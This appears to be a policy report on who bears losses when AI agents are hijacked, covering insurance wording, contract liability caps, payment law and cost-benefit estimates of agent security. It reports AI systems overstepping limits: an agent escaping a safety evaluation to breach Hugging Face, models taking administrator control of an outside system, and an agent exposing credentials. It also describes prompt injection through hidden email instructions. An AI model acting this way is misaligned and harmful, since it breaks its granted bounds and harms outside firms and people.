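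If the retailer in the example kept 30% of a $5m loss under a fixed premium, it would spend about $73,000 on security, a third of what it would spend uninsured. Deductibles and low limits therefore preserve part of the incentive even when the insurer never looks at the firm's security.

Insurers also reject some claims entirely, though fewer than their reputation might suggest. The broker Willis Towers Watson examined 4,650 cyber claims in more than 90 countries and found that 92% of the potentially covered losses firms reported fell within their policies. Those policies covered older kinds of incident, and insurers had spent years refining the wording for them.

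### What policies say about AI

In September 2026 RAND published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, for which Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson read policy forms that insurers had filed with US state regulators. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, they sorted insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that expressly cover them, and "silent" insurers, whose policies do neither. RAND identified the excluding insurers directly from the filings and inferred the silent group, the largest, by elimination. An insurer can be silent in one type of policy and exclude AI losses in another.

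The most discussed exclusions come from Verisk's ISO unit, which drafts standard wording for American insurers. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add exclusions for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI. More than 80% of US property and casualty policies use ISO forms, but RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted these exclusions. The exclusions apply to general liability policies, which businesses buy mainly for accidents such as a customer's fall. The stolen refunds and most of the repair bills from a hijacked agent would normally fall under cyber or crime insurance, so the exclusions would make little difference to the furniture shop.

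The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a far broader exclusion for some of its specialist policies. It applies to the use, development and deployment of AI, as well as staff training, public statements about AI and relationships with AI vendors. Under that wording, a claim could fail because the shop's staff were poorly trained on the agent, even if the customers' loss resembled an ordinary data leak.

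Affirmative policies, which name the AI losses they cover, are few and differ widely. Munich Re covers losses from a model that performs badly, along with bias and privacy violations. AXA XL offers an addition to its cyber policies that covers firms developing their own AI applications against tampering with the training data. In March 2024, Coalition added cover for AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, including instructions that use faked voices or video. The specialist insurers Armilla and AIUC sell separate AI policies.

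Most insurers have "silent coverage", meaning the policy wording neither includes nor excludes losses caused by AI. RAND concludes that this keeps a payout possible but makes a dispute more likely. A policyholder can reasonably expect payment if the policy would cover the same loss without AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market with no clear standard yet. Lawsuits over generative AI don't yet settle how a coverage dispute would end. By RAND's count, most of them concern developers' use of other people's work.

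CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers are "regulating by withdrawal", but RAND's survey found that most insurers haven't withdrawn cover, at least in writing. Still, restrictions are spreading in particular areas. In April 2026, Life Insurance International relayed a Financial Times report that QBE and Beazley had drafted tighter limits on some AI-related claims. QBE set a lower cap on payouts when criminals break into a company's language model and use it at the company's expense.

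### When an authorised agent causes the loss

Cyber policies usually pay after a defined event, and many define that event in terms of an intruder. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, quotes one policy that defines a computer attack to include "an unauthorized person gaining access to the computer system". The definition also covers viruses and attacks that overload a system.

Suppose a thief steals the furniture shop's payment key and sends refunds to himself. He is an unauthorised person using the shop's account, so the policy probably applies, subject to its terms on stolen money. Now suppose he sends the email with hidden instructions instead and never logs in. The agent reads the message, as it is supposed to, then uses its own valid key to send a refund, which it is allowed to do. The shop could argue that the thief gained access through the agent, but the insurer could answer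 that he only sent an email.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, additions and exclusions, using mainly what insurers say publicly. It gives the question of whether prompt injection counts as unauthorised access as an example of a case that depends on contested wording. The paper uses marketing material as evidence of affirmative cover, so its results show what insurers advertise and may overstate what they would pay.

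Reed Smith's *Navigating cyber risk* warns that when a criminal tricks an employee into sending money, insurers may argue that the policy excludes the loss because nobody gained unauthorised access and the company made the transfer voluntarily. The law firm advises companies to negotiate wording that restores cover for deception. An AI agent tricked by an email is in much the same position as the employee, but a policy that covers deception of a "person" might not cover deception of software.

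An agent can also cause a loss with no criminal involved. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report from August, gives the example of an agent that a company lets into its network to repair security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through other systems and exposes sensitive data. Because the company let the agent in, there may have been no unauthorised access at the start.

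MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers reviewing their policy wording, according to the same report. Most are clarifying how existing policies apply to AI instead of adding exclusions. QBE says its cyber policies still cover losses if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, so a data leak might count even if an agent started it. Some in the industry are discussing narrower exclusions, including one for an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision.

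Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) suggests that crime insurance or cover for professional and technology errors might pay instead, depending on the facts. The firm recommends checking whether each policy requires an outside attacker, malicious intent or unauthorised credentials. It also recommends keeping logs of the agent's instructions, permissions and decisions, which would help prove a claim. Neither policy might cover the loss, however, if the cyber insurer blames a bad decision and the professional insurer blames an attack.

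### Whether the market can catch up

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing liability policies already provide silent coverage of AI, and Abraham and Sharkey expect affirmative policies to grow as cyber-insurance did. They put the US cyber-insurance market at $16.6bn. The Reuters report cites a Munich Re estimate of nearly $15bn for the global market in 2025, so the two figures must use different definitions or periods. By either figure the market is large, and it began with small policies much like today's AI cover.

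According to Woods, the cyber-insurance market grew for two decades while buyers favoured insurers with low standards, so its growth isn't evidence that insurance made firms more careful. AI insurance could grow in the same way.

Insurers have ended silent coverage before. The NotPetya malware of 2017 caused losses under policies not written with cyberattacks in mind. Lloyd's of London later required certain property contracts to expressly cover or exclude cyber losses by 2020, as Leung and colleagues recount. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suggest that regulators set a similar deadline for AI. They expect that insurers could offer policies expressly covering agents, with limits in the billions of dollars, by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates. Trout's employer, AIUC, would benefit from such a market, and not all the paper's contributors endorse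 every claim.

Their proposal relies on testing the agents themselves. An insurer might hire testers to attack the furniture shop's agent with hundreds of deceptive emails, then set the premium according to how often the agent sent a false refund and how large a refund its permissions allowed. This would reward security directly, as in the third row of the table. Insurers also wouldn't have to wait years for claims to accumulate. The length of the tasks that agents can complete on their own is doubling about every four months, so a premium based on last year's losses would reflect the risks of older agents rather than those now in use.

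A test has a similar but less severe problem, because the shop may change the model or add a new tool the week after the insurer approves the agent. Cyber insurers already face something like this and have responded by monitoring between renewals. Coalition, for instance, runs decoy systems to detect new attacks and warns its policyholders. An insurer of agents would need continuing access to a firm's settings, which many firms may not want to give.

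The harder problem is that many agents can fail at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1m loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10m a year and would pay more than $20m in fewer than one year in 500. If all the clients use the same model and a single flaw would hit them all, the average is still $10m, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1bn in the other. It would need far more capital to be sure of paying, and would have to charge for it.

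Real clients fall between these extremes. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments of the large models that agents run on, so a flaw in one provider's model could affect a large share of an insurer's clients. The damage would still depend on what each client had allowed its agents to do, so an insurer could reward narrow permissions even though no single deployer can fix the shared model. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses from failures at model providers for now, which would leave the deployer with that risk.

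*A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) describes other products that developed alongside cyber policies, including warranties and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. Bonds might spread the cost of a shared failure more widely, but they would do little to make a particular shop more careful unless its own premium still depended on its security.

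### Whether an exclusion makes the deployer more careful

Excluding agent losses from a policy returns the whole private loss to the deployer. If the retailer had full cover above its deductible at a fixed premium, the exclusion would raise its spending on protections from nothing to $216,000. If its insurer had required $300,000 of protections for cover, the exclusion would lower its spending to the same $216,000. An exclusion therefore increases care when it replaces lax insurance and can reduce it when it replaces strict insurance. The evidence on pricing suggests that lax insurance is common. Even with an exclusion, nearly universal requirements such as multi-factor authentication would usually still apply, because the firm still wants cover for other attacks.

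Silent coverage can create some moral hazard for the retailer without requiring any security measures in return. If the retailer thinks there is an even chance that the insurer will pay, it expects an attack to cost it $2.75m on average and spends about $135,000 on security. The insurer may not have asked about agents or charged for the risk they add. Trout and colleagues report a gap between insurers' beliefs and firms' practices. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

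The exclusion can affect behaviour only if managers know about it. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, but the point is reasonable. A large company has staff or brokers to read the wording, but a furniture shop probably learns of the exclusion when it makes a claim.

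A firm that does know may also use agents less. About 60% of business leaders in a survey cited by Trout and colleagues said they had slowed their adoption of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions. For a risky job, using agents less could be better than buying another filter, but it could also mean forgoing agents that would have been worth the risk with insurance. CSIS argues that, for many American businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. That seems too strong for agents, since business spending on advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025 while most of the risk fell under policies that didn't mention it.

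The exclusion also removes money that could have compensated people outside the firm. Suppose the furniture shop's agent causes customers $300,000 of harm for which they could successfully sue, and the shop has only $100,000. A liability policy could have paid them in full. Without one, $200,000 of that harm goes uncompensated.

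## Who bears the loss when an agent is hijacked

When an attacker hijacks an agent, the loss usually falls first on whoever owns the money, accounts or data that the agent can reach. A deployer that owns these assets has a strong reason of its own to protect the agent. If they belong to clients or customers, most of the harm falls on people outside the firm, and contracts and courts shift little of it back to the deployer.

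### How a hijacked agent differs from a stolen database

When a thief copies the furniture shop's customer database, the shop still has the original and can trade as usual the next morning. Any fraud against its customers may come much later. But a thief who takes over the shop's agent can send refunds, cancel orders and write to customers the same afternoon.

The harm from a copied database is largely settled once the thief has the copy. With an agent that acts, the loss is roughly how fast it can do damage multiplied by the time until somebody stops it. Suppose the shop limits refunds to $500 each and 20 an hour. An attacker can then take at most $10,000 an hour, so if the staff notice and stop the agent after three hours, the shop has lost up to $30,000. The shop can reduce the loss by lowering the refund limits or responding sooner, and its bank may recover some of the money, whereas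 nobody can recall leaked letters.

An attacker with an agent's tokens can enter every system that accepts them, including systems that belong to other companies, whereas a database theft exposes only what that database contains. A firm usually knows how many customer records it keeps, but it may have no list of the tokens its agents hold or of what each one allows.

Immediate loss also makes it easier to hold somebody responsible. If a hijacked agent empties someone's account, the victim has the concrete injury that *TransUnion v. Ramirez* requires and can show when it happened. In this respect, a deployer may end up paying for more of the harm to outsiders than a firm that leaks data does. But a hijacked agent can also copy a database, and the people whose data it copies then face the same difficulties as victims of other data breaches.

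### Losses so far

Drift, an AI chat agent made by the sales-software company Salesloft, talks to visitors on clients' websites. It saves information from those conversations to the clients' Salesforce accounts, where they keep their customer records, and it held an access token for each client. Attackers got into Salesloft's code repository in early 2025 and eventually reached those tokens. For about ten days in August, they used the tokens to copy clients' Salesforce records. Google's threat-intelligence group counted more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

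The attackers then searched the copied text for more passwords and keys. Cloudflare, an internet-infrastructure company, found 104 of its access tokens in support messages taken from its account and replaced them all, though it had seen no misuse. Salesloft took Drift offline for a time. Each client had to investigate its own records and warn its own customers, many of whom had probably never heard of Drift. The failure was at the vendor, but a cheap setting protected one client, the identity-software company Okta. It had set its Salesforce account to accept connections only from approved internet addresses, so the stolen token didn't work there.

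Moltbook is a discussion site where AI agents post and people can only read. Its founder said he "didn't write one line of code" for it, because AI wrote the whole site. Li recounts in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that the security firm Wiz found a database key in the page's source code within days of the site's launch in January 2026. The key exposed 1.5 million tokens, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages. Anyone with the key could also rewrite the posts that agents were reading, planting instructions in thousands of agents at once. The site briefly went offline to fix the flaw. Li mentions no resulting theft, so the known harm is mostly the trouble of replacing tokens. If a criminal had found the key first, the agents' owners would have borne the losses, in whatever accounts they had connected.

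Many of those agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that can read its user's email, manage a calendar and run commands on a computer. Users extend it with add-ons from a public marketplace called ClawHub. Li reports that by February 2026 a review had found 341 malicious add-ons, which had compromised more than 9,000 installations. A malicious add-on can use much of the access the user gave the agent. The user is also the deployer, and so bears most of the loss. That loss is hard to recover from anyone else, because the add-ons' publishers are criminals and open-source licences normally disclaim all liability for the program itself.

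In November 2026, Udinmwen reported that a coding assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, with no attacker involved. This exposed passwords to the firm's live systems and tokens for its human-resources software. The firm pays to replace all of them, but its employees would be the victims if someone misused the tokens first.

In the largest case, the deployer's own money was at stake. The Record reported in November that hackers had stolen about $6.3bn from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, and that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the preparation took months and included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no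 AI. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the whole $6.3bn to weak agent security.

Binance bears most of the loss as long as it can honour its customers' balances. An exchange that can't passes the loss on to its customers. After the exchange Mt. Gox lost hundreds of thousands of bitcoins and went bankrupt in 2014, its customers waited ten years for the main repayments to begin.

### Agents that attack other people's systems

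In September 2026 Spain's data protection agency reported its first breach blamed on an autonomous agent. *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Markovic, 2026) describes how the agent scanned files for weaknesses, logged in to a company's network, found a flaw in an application, altered personal records and reached invoices. The agent was the intruder's own tool, so the case belongs with ordinary break-ins rather than hijackings. The agency's account rests on the company's first notification and may change.

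Some agents have broken into other companies' systems without a criminal directing them. In July 2026, an agent escaped from a safety evaluation and breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Novak Jones (2026) reports in *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models' Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies* that California has since sued OpenAI over its models' attacks on Hugging Face and other companies, accusing it of developing a dangerous product.

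Anthropic's models did something similar during tests that an error had left connected to the internet. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that one of them found a stored password, took administrator control of an outside company's system and viewed one person's personal data. Although nobody had hijacked these agents, the companies that ran them chose the network access and strangers bore the first loss, so the companies' incentives resemble those of a deployer whose agent mainly endangers others.

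### What the contracts say

When an attacker tricks the furniture shop's agent, the weakness may lie in the model, in a tool or in the shop's own settings. The shop could try to recover its loss from the model provider or the tool provider, and its customers could try to recover theirs from either provider or from the shop.

| Who has lost money | Whom they might claim from | The usual obstacle |
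|---|---|---|
| The deployer | Model provider or tool vendor | A contract that caps liability |
| A business customer of the deployer | The deployer | The deployer's own cap |
| A consumer | The deployer or a bank | A small loss that is costly to prove |
| A stranger | Whichever company was careless | Negligence law rarely covers purely financial loss |

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that build on its models. According to the copy on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the liability clause excludes indirect losses such as lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data. With some exceptions, it also limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Cohere, a rival provider, uses the same 12-month limit. Consumers who use Anthropic's services can recover at most six months' fees or $100, whichever is more, so someone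 who pays $20 a month can recover up to $120.

Suppose the shop pays its model provider $500 a month and a hijacking costs it $100,000. Even if the shop proves that the model was entirely to blame, it recovers at most $6,000. If 10,000 similar shops suffer the same loss through one flaw in the model, together they lose $1bn and the provider owes at most $60m. The provider owes nothing for losses above the cap, though it may lose customers.

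Such clauses are normal in software. ConductAtlas' *Aggregate Liability Cap at Six-Month Fees or $100* counts liability caps in the terms of 292 of 352 platforms. They may also be sensible, because a provider can't see whether a customer has connected its model to a recipe collection or a bank account. If it insured every customer's choices, it would have to charge careful customers for the losses of careless ones. The cap leaves the loss with the deployer, who chose the permissions, but it also leaves the provider with little legal reason to make its model harder to trick. In Tsoy's model, customers give providers a financial reason by paying more for safer AI models, but only if they can tell which ones are safer.

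An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal costs, and many contracts require the user to indemnify the provider. ConductAtlas' *User Indemnification of Anthropic Parties* finds such clauses at 233 of the 352 platforms. A customer of the furniture shop never agreed to the provider's cap, so the customer can sue the provider for the full amount. If the shop's contract has an indemnity that covers the claim, the provider can then make the shop pay. Anthropic also makes its users responsible for all activity under their accounts, which would normally include anything done by a thief with a stolen password.

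Providers also indemnify customers, mostly against copyright claims. Anthropic, for example, defends business customers against claims that its models infringe copyright. But JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* notes exceptions for certain claims about the customer's own prompts and for combinations of the service with other companies' technology. A similar exception in a security indemnity would remove much of its value, because a hijacked agent nearly always combines the provider's service with other companies' technology.

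Large customers can negotiate better terms. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, discloses indemnities with no cap. A furniture shop that accepts the standard terms online doesn't have that bargaining power.

In a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic warned that its caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what autonomous agents do, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Companies have good reason to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, because investors can sue over one that they left out. The warning shows that the question is open, but it is little evidence of how likely the caps are to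 fail.

Even without a cap, a provider can pay only what it has. Anthropic's IPO filing says that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

### Whose act it is

Li writes that agents are tools and that the law attributes their actions to their owners, a principle he says "is not in serious dispute." He cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that because AI agents have no intentions, responsibility falls on the people or companies they act for.

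In the most often cited case, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. Nobody had hijacked the chatbot, but the tribunal's reasoning would probably also make a company liable for a promise that an attacker caused its chatbot to make, at least if the customer believed it in good faith.

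The principle leaves open which company is responsible. In July 2024 a federal court in California let a discrimination case proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using its software. Both the vendor and its clients might therefore be liable. Anthropic also wrote in its draft prospectus that it is unsettled whether and when an agent's action legally binds its deployer. According to Free Press Journal, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has suggested that liability falls on the developers or users who instruct an agent, but also asked whether an innocent user should be liable for a result that nobody foresaw.

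Older fraud cases show how a court might divide the loss from a hijacked mailbox. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), one car dealer agreed to buy 20 vehicles from another for about $736,000. A hacker in the seller's email account sent false bank details, and the buyer paid the hacker. The trial court ordered the buyer to pay again. The appeals court sent the case back for the trial court to decide which dealer had been better placed to prevent the fraud. If the furniture shop's agent emailed false bank details to a customer from the shop's real address, the same test would often favour the customer. Such a rule makes the firm bear losses that would otherwise fall on others, and does so more reliably when the firm was careless.

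Victims who have no contract with the deployer usually have to prove negligence: that the firm failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss. American courts often refuse such claims when the loss is purely financial. One exception is *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that an employer had a duty to protect its employees' data and could be liable for their financial losses. An employee whose payroll details leaked through a carelessly secured agent would have a similar argument.

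No established standard yet defines reasonable care for an agent. Many legal scholars think that carelessness or a product defect will usually be infeasible to prove because AI decisions are opaque, and some conclude that companies selling AI should pay for harm regardless of fault. Mark Geistfeld disputes that conclusion in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (abstract on LexBlog), arguing that the usual analysis is biased towards it. Proof may be easier than those scholars fear when an agent is hijacked, because a court doesn't need to understand why the model obeyed a malicious email to see that a shop let it send unlimited refunds.

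### Payments and products

Consumers have strong protection against unauthorised payments. In the United States, someone who reports a stolen debit card within two business days loses at most $50, and the bank bears the rest unless it can recover the money elsewhere. The EU sets a similar limit of €50.

Lawmakers wrote these rules for people and cards, so the rules don't fit agents neatly. Under the US rules, a consumer who gives someone a card is fully liable if that person spends more than agreed, until the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized. A bank might treat a shopping agent with access to the consumer's account the same way if the agent simply buys the wrong thing. If an attacker hijacked the agent, the consumer has a better argument against being liable, because the attacker never had permission to spend anything. There is no settled rule on which comparison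 applies.

The furniture shop wouldn't get this protection, because the rules cover only consumer accounts. Under American state law, a business generally bears the loss from a fraudulent wire transfer or similar payment if it had agreed with its bank on a reasonable security check and the bank followed it in good faith. The exception is when the business can prove that the thief didn't get in through its own staff or systems. A hijacked agent that uses a valid key passes the check from inside the shop's systems. Deployers therefore bear nearly all of the loss when their own agents give money away, which is the opposite of what usually happens with leaked data.

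In Europe, a new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems that users reach over the internet. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court can consider cybersecurity when it decides whether a product was defective. The maker is still liable if a hacker exploited the flaw, and it can't exclude that liability through a contract with the victim. In the United States, by contrast, whether AI is a product or a service remains open, as Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus.

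That would override the caps, but only for a narrow range of harm. Individuals can claim only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work. Purely financial losses and violations of privacy don't count. Under the directive, the maker of a hijacked assistant might have to pay if it wiped a family's photographs, but probably not if it emptied their bank account or published their letters.

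The directive also applies mainly to a product's manufacturer. The furniture shop isn't the manufacturer of an agent it bought unless it substantially modifies the agent. The new rules therefore give model providers and tool vendors some reason to prevent physical harm and lost data, but do little about the permissions a deployer grants.

### How few lawsuits concern deployers

RAND's September 2026 report on AI insurance examined a database of 249 American lawsuits over generative AI. According to Hinton, 150 of them, or 60%, accuse developers of violating intellectual property or training their models improperly. Some of the other 99 also target developers, over what their chatbots told people. Sellers (2026) writes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that deployers "barely register" in the data.

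The incidents differ from the lawsuits but include just as few hijacked agents. Of 713 public incidents that RAND examined, 599 involved misinformation or deepfakes, and the other 114 cover every remaining kind of harm. RAND warns that such incident reports are not fully confirmed. Firms also have little reason to publicise a fraud in which only they lost money.

Lawsuit counts can understate deployers' losses and liability. If a firm's agent gives away the firm's own money, nobody else has a reason to sue, so the loss never appears in the count, however large it is. Businesses also tend to settle disputes with each other privately or through arbitration. Agents with broad access are recent, and data-breach lawsuits commonly take years. Generative-AI lawsuits in the United States rose by 978% from 2021 to 2025, although from a very small base, according to figures from the broker Gallagher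 Re in Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026).

Lawyers prefer defendants who can pay. If a small company's agent is hijacked and harms thousands of people, the victims' lawyers may sue the model provider instead, even when the permissions the company gave the agent caused most of the damage. Victims might then receive more money, but the company would have less reason to be careful unless the provider could recover the money from it.

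The counts show that courts have not yet established how much a careless deployer owes in damages. A manager trying to estimate the damages from a hijacked agent has almost no past awards to consult.

### Which agents mainly endanger others

The best guide to who will suffer is whose property the agent's credentials open. The task matters less.

| Agent | What its credentials open | Who probably loses most |
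|---|---|---|
| Pays suppliers' invoices | The deployer's bank account | Deployer |
| Sends refunds | The deployer's payment processor | Deployer |
| Manages a firm's own servers | Its cloud-computing account | Deployer, and customers if the service stops |
| Writes software for internal use | Passwords on the developer's computer | Deployer, unless those passwords open records about others |
| Answers customers' email | Their letters and addresses, and the firm's name | Customers |
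| Handles payroll or medical records | Records about employees or patients | The people in the records |
| Serves many companies, as Drift did | Clients' accounts | Clients and their customers |

The furniture shop's agent belongs in two rows because it holds a payment key and a mailbox token. In the earlier example, a hijacking cost the shop $100,000 and outsiders $300,000. Suppose misuse of the payment key causes $80,000 of the shop's loss, and misuse of the mailbox token causes the other $20,000 and all of the outsiders' loss. Each credential has a 10% chance of being misused in a year. For $5,000 a year per credential, the shop could buy a restriction that cuts that chance to 2%.

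Restricting the payment key saves the shop $6,400 a year on average, so the shop pays for that protection. Restricting the mailbox saves the shop only $1,600, so it doesn't pay for that, although the restriction would save everyone combined $25,600. The shop can therefore protect its own money sensibly and still leave its customers' messages exposed, a difference that an average over the whole agent would hide.

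Who bears the loss can also depend on its size. If an agent that pays invoices is hijacked, the loss falls mainly on its deployer until the theft exceeds what the deployer owns. After that, suppliers, employees and lenders lose money too.

It is hardest to say who bears the loss when the hijacked agent serves other businesses. Most of the immediate harm from the Drift theft fell on Salesloft's clients, which have security staff and can cancel a contract or demand better terms. But a customer who mentioned a password in a message to one of those clients' support desks had no say in which chat agent the company used, and would struggle to find out how the password got out.

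## How strong the incentive to secure agents is

A rough estimate suggests that a large listed firm would spend about 40% of what would be best for everyone on securing an agent, a mid-sized software vendor 28% and a start-up 11%. Most of the inputs are guesses, and the listed firm's shortfall nearly disappears if investors react as they might to an ordinary breach. Surveys find weak protection at many firms, but some of it looks too weak even for the firms' own good, which small penalties can't explain.

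### Three deployers and one serious hijacking

The listed firm is worth $20bn. Its internal agent pays suppliers and manages payroll records for 40,000 employees. The software vendor earns $50m a year from 700 business clients, and its agent holds an access token for each of them, as Drift did. The start-up has $500,000 in assets, no insurance, and an agent that reads the email of 50,000 users.

The estimate covers only a serious hijacking, because many incidents cost little or nothing. Nearly half of the roughly 70,000 insurance claims Verizon examined had no recorded loss, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon Business study finds median breach costs have nearly doubled since 2019*.

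In the table, "measured" inputs come from incidents involving agents, "borrowed" inputs come from ordinary breaches, and "assumed" inputs are guesses. Almost none are measured, because insurers have no history of settled claims for AI agents yet (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*).

| | Listed firm | Software vendor | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair and notices | $4m, borrowed | $1m, borrowed | $0.2m, assumed |
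| Lost sales | $0, assumed | $4m, assumed | $0.2m, assumed |
| Expected fines and settlements | $1m, borrowed | $0.5m, assumed | $1m, assumed |
| Own operating loss | $5m, assumed | $0.5m, assumed | $0.1m, assumed |
| Paid by the insurer | −$4m, assumed | −$1.4m, borrowed | $0, assumed |
| Bills the firm can't pay | $0, assumed | $0, assumed | −$1m, assumed |
| Private loss | $6m | $4.6m | $0.5m |
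| External loss | $4m, mixed | $20m, mixed | $5m, mixed |
| Social loss | $14m | $26m | $5.5m |
| Yearly chance without extra protection | 10%, assumed | 10%, assumed | 10%, assumed |
| Yearly spending that halves the chance | $250,000, assumed | $100,000, assumed | $25,000, assumed |

The social loss includes whatever the insurer pays, because insurance moves a loss without removing it.

For the listed firm, repair, fines and settlements total $5m, close to the $5.87m mean in Romanosky's data and the 2026 average of $4.99m reported by IBM (2026), which sells security services. The operating loss lies between $55,000, the typical cost of a redirected invoice, and $10m, which is rare. The external loss is an assumed four hours per employee spent dealing with the leak, valued at the $25 an hour that the Equifax settlement allowed. It does not include harm from an attacker who uses a company's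 agent to reach its business partners, for instance by putting malware into files they routinely exchange. Hengesbaugh calls this the wild card in *Thought for the week*.

The vendor's repair bill is about equal to the cost of an insured incident in the most expensive tenth. Its lost sales are calculated on the assumption that 5% of clients leave, that each would have stayed two more years, and that 80% of their fees would have been profit. The insurer pays 70% of the other costs, in line with payouts to small and medium-sized firms.

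The estimate of the vendor's external loss uses the table's only measured input, the roughly 700 organisations that the Drift theft may have affected. If each spends $25,000 on investigation and repair, the typical amount in Verizon's claims, they lose a total of $17.5m. Subtracting the $0.5m the vendor pays them and adding a guess of $3m for harm to their own customers gives $20m. The true figure could be far higher. Incidents that reach firms through a supplier make up only about 2% of Verizon's claims, but they cost more than double the average and in extreme cases over $100m, according to Paubox's *Verizon's Breach Impact Study finds high liability costs in healthcare* (2026). Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the 2024 outage caused by the security company CrowdStrike cost the 500 largest US companies $5.4bn, although no attacker was involved.

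The start-up's own costs use up its $500,000, so it can't pay the $1m it would owe in fines and settlements. Its users bear $5m in costs, counting the same four hours for each.

No reliable figure exists for the yearly chance of a serious hijacking. A survey described in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) found that three in four organisations had an AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year, but many of those cases involved an agent going somewhere it wasn't supposed to, with no attacker. The effect of protection is just as uncertain. In a survey of 70 security chiefs by BCG, a consulting firm, those whose companies used more AI-specific controls also reported more success against AI threats, but this doesn't show how much risk falls for each dollar spent.

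### What the spending formula gives

The Gordon-Loeb formula is easier to use here if h stands for the yearly spending that halves the attacker's chance, which is 1/α in the earlier notation. With v as the yearly chance and L as the loss, the best spending is

z = √(h × v × L) − h

or nothing if vL is below h. For the vendor, the square root of $100,000 × 0.1 × $4.6m is about $214,000, so it spends $114,000. Replacing $4.6m with the social loss of $26m gives $410,000.

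| | Listed firm | Software vendor | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private optimum | $137,000 | $114,000 | $10,000 |
| Social optimum | $342,000 | $410,000 | $92,000 |
| Social divided by private | 2.5 | 3.6 | 8.9 |
| Average yearly cost of the gap to everyone combined | $108,000 | $407,000 | $190,000 |

The start-up has the largest gap relative to its spending, but the vendor's gap costs the most. The vendor's mistakes affect 700 other companies, although its own loss is smaller than the listed firm's.

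The ratio depends on v and h only through v/h, so doubling the chance of a hijacking has the same effect on it as halving the cost of protection.

| Change | Listed firm | Software vendor | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 3.6 | 8.9 |
| Chance halved, or protection twice as expensive | 7.1 | 5.0 | Firm spends nothing |
| Chance doubled, or protection half as expensive | 2.0 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
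| External loss halved | 2.2 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| External loss doubled | 3.1 | 5.1 | 13.2 |

A high ratio doesn't always mean a large problem. If the listed firm's chance of a hijacking falls to 5%, the ratio rises to 7.1 because the firm's own spending falls to $24,000, but the gap in dollars shrinks from about $204,000 to $144,000.

More than half of the listed firm's gap comes from insurance. If its premium followed its risk closely, the firm would bear the full $10m and spend $250,000, which would lower the ratio to 1.4.

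The share price matters even more, though only one of the three firms is listed. If a breach cut that firm's value by half a percent, the middle of the range for an ordinary breach, its shareholders would lose $100m, including repair bills and fines. The firm would then spend $1.33m, against a social optimum of $1.39m. Whether a large listed firm underinvests in this example therefore depends mostly on the fall in its share price, which the event studies can't reliably distinguish from zero.

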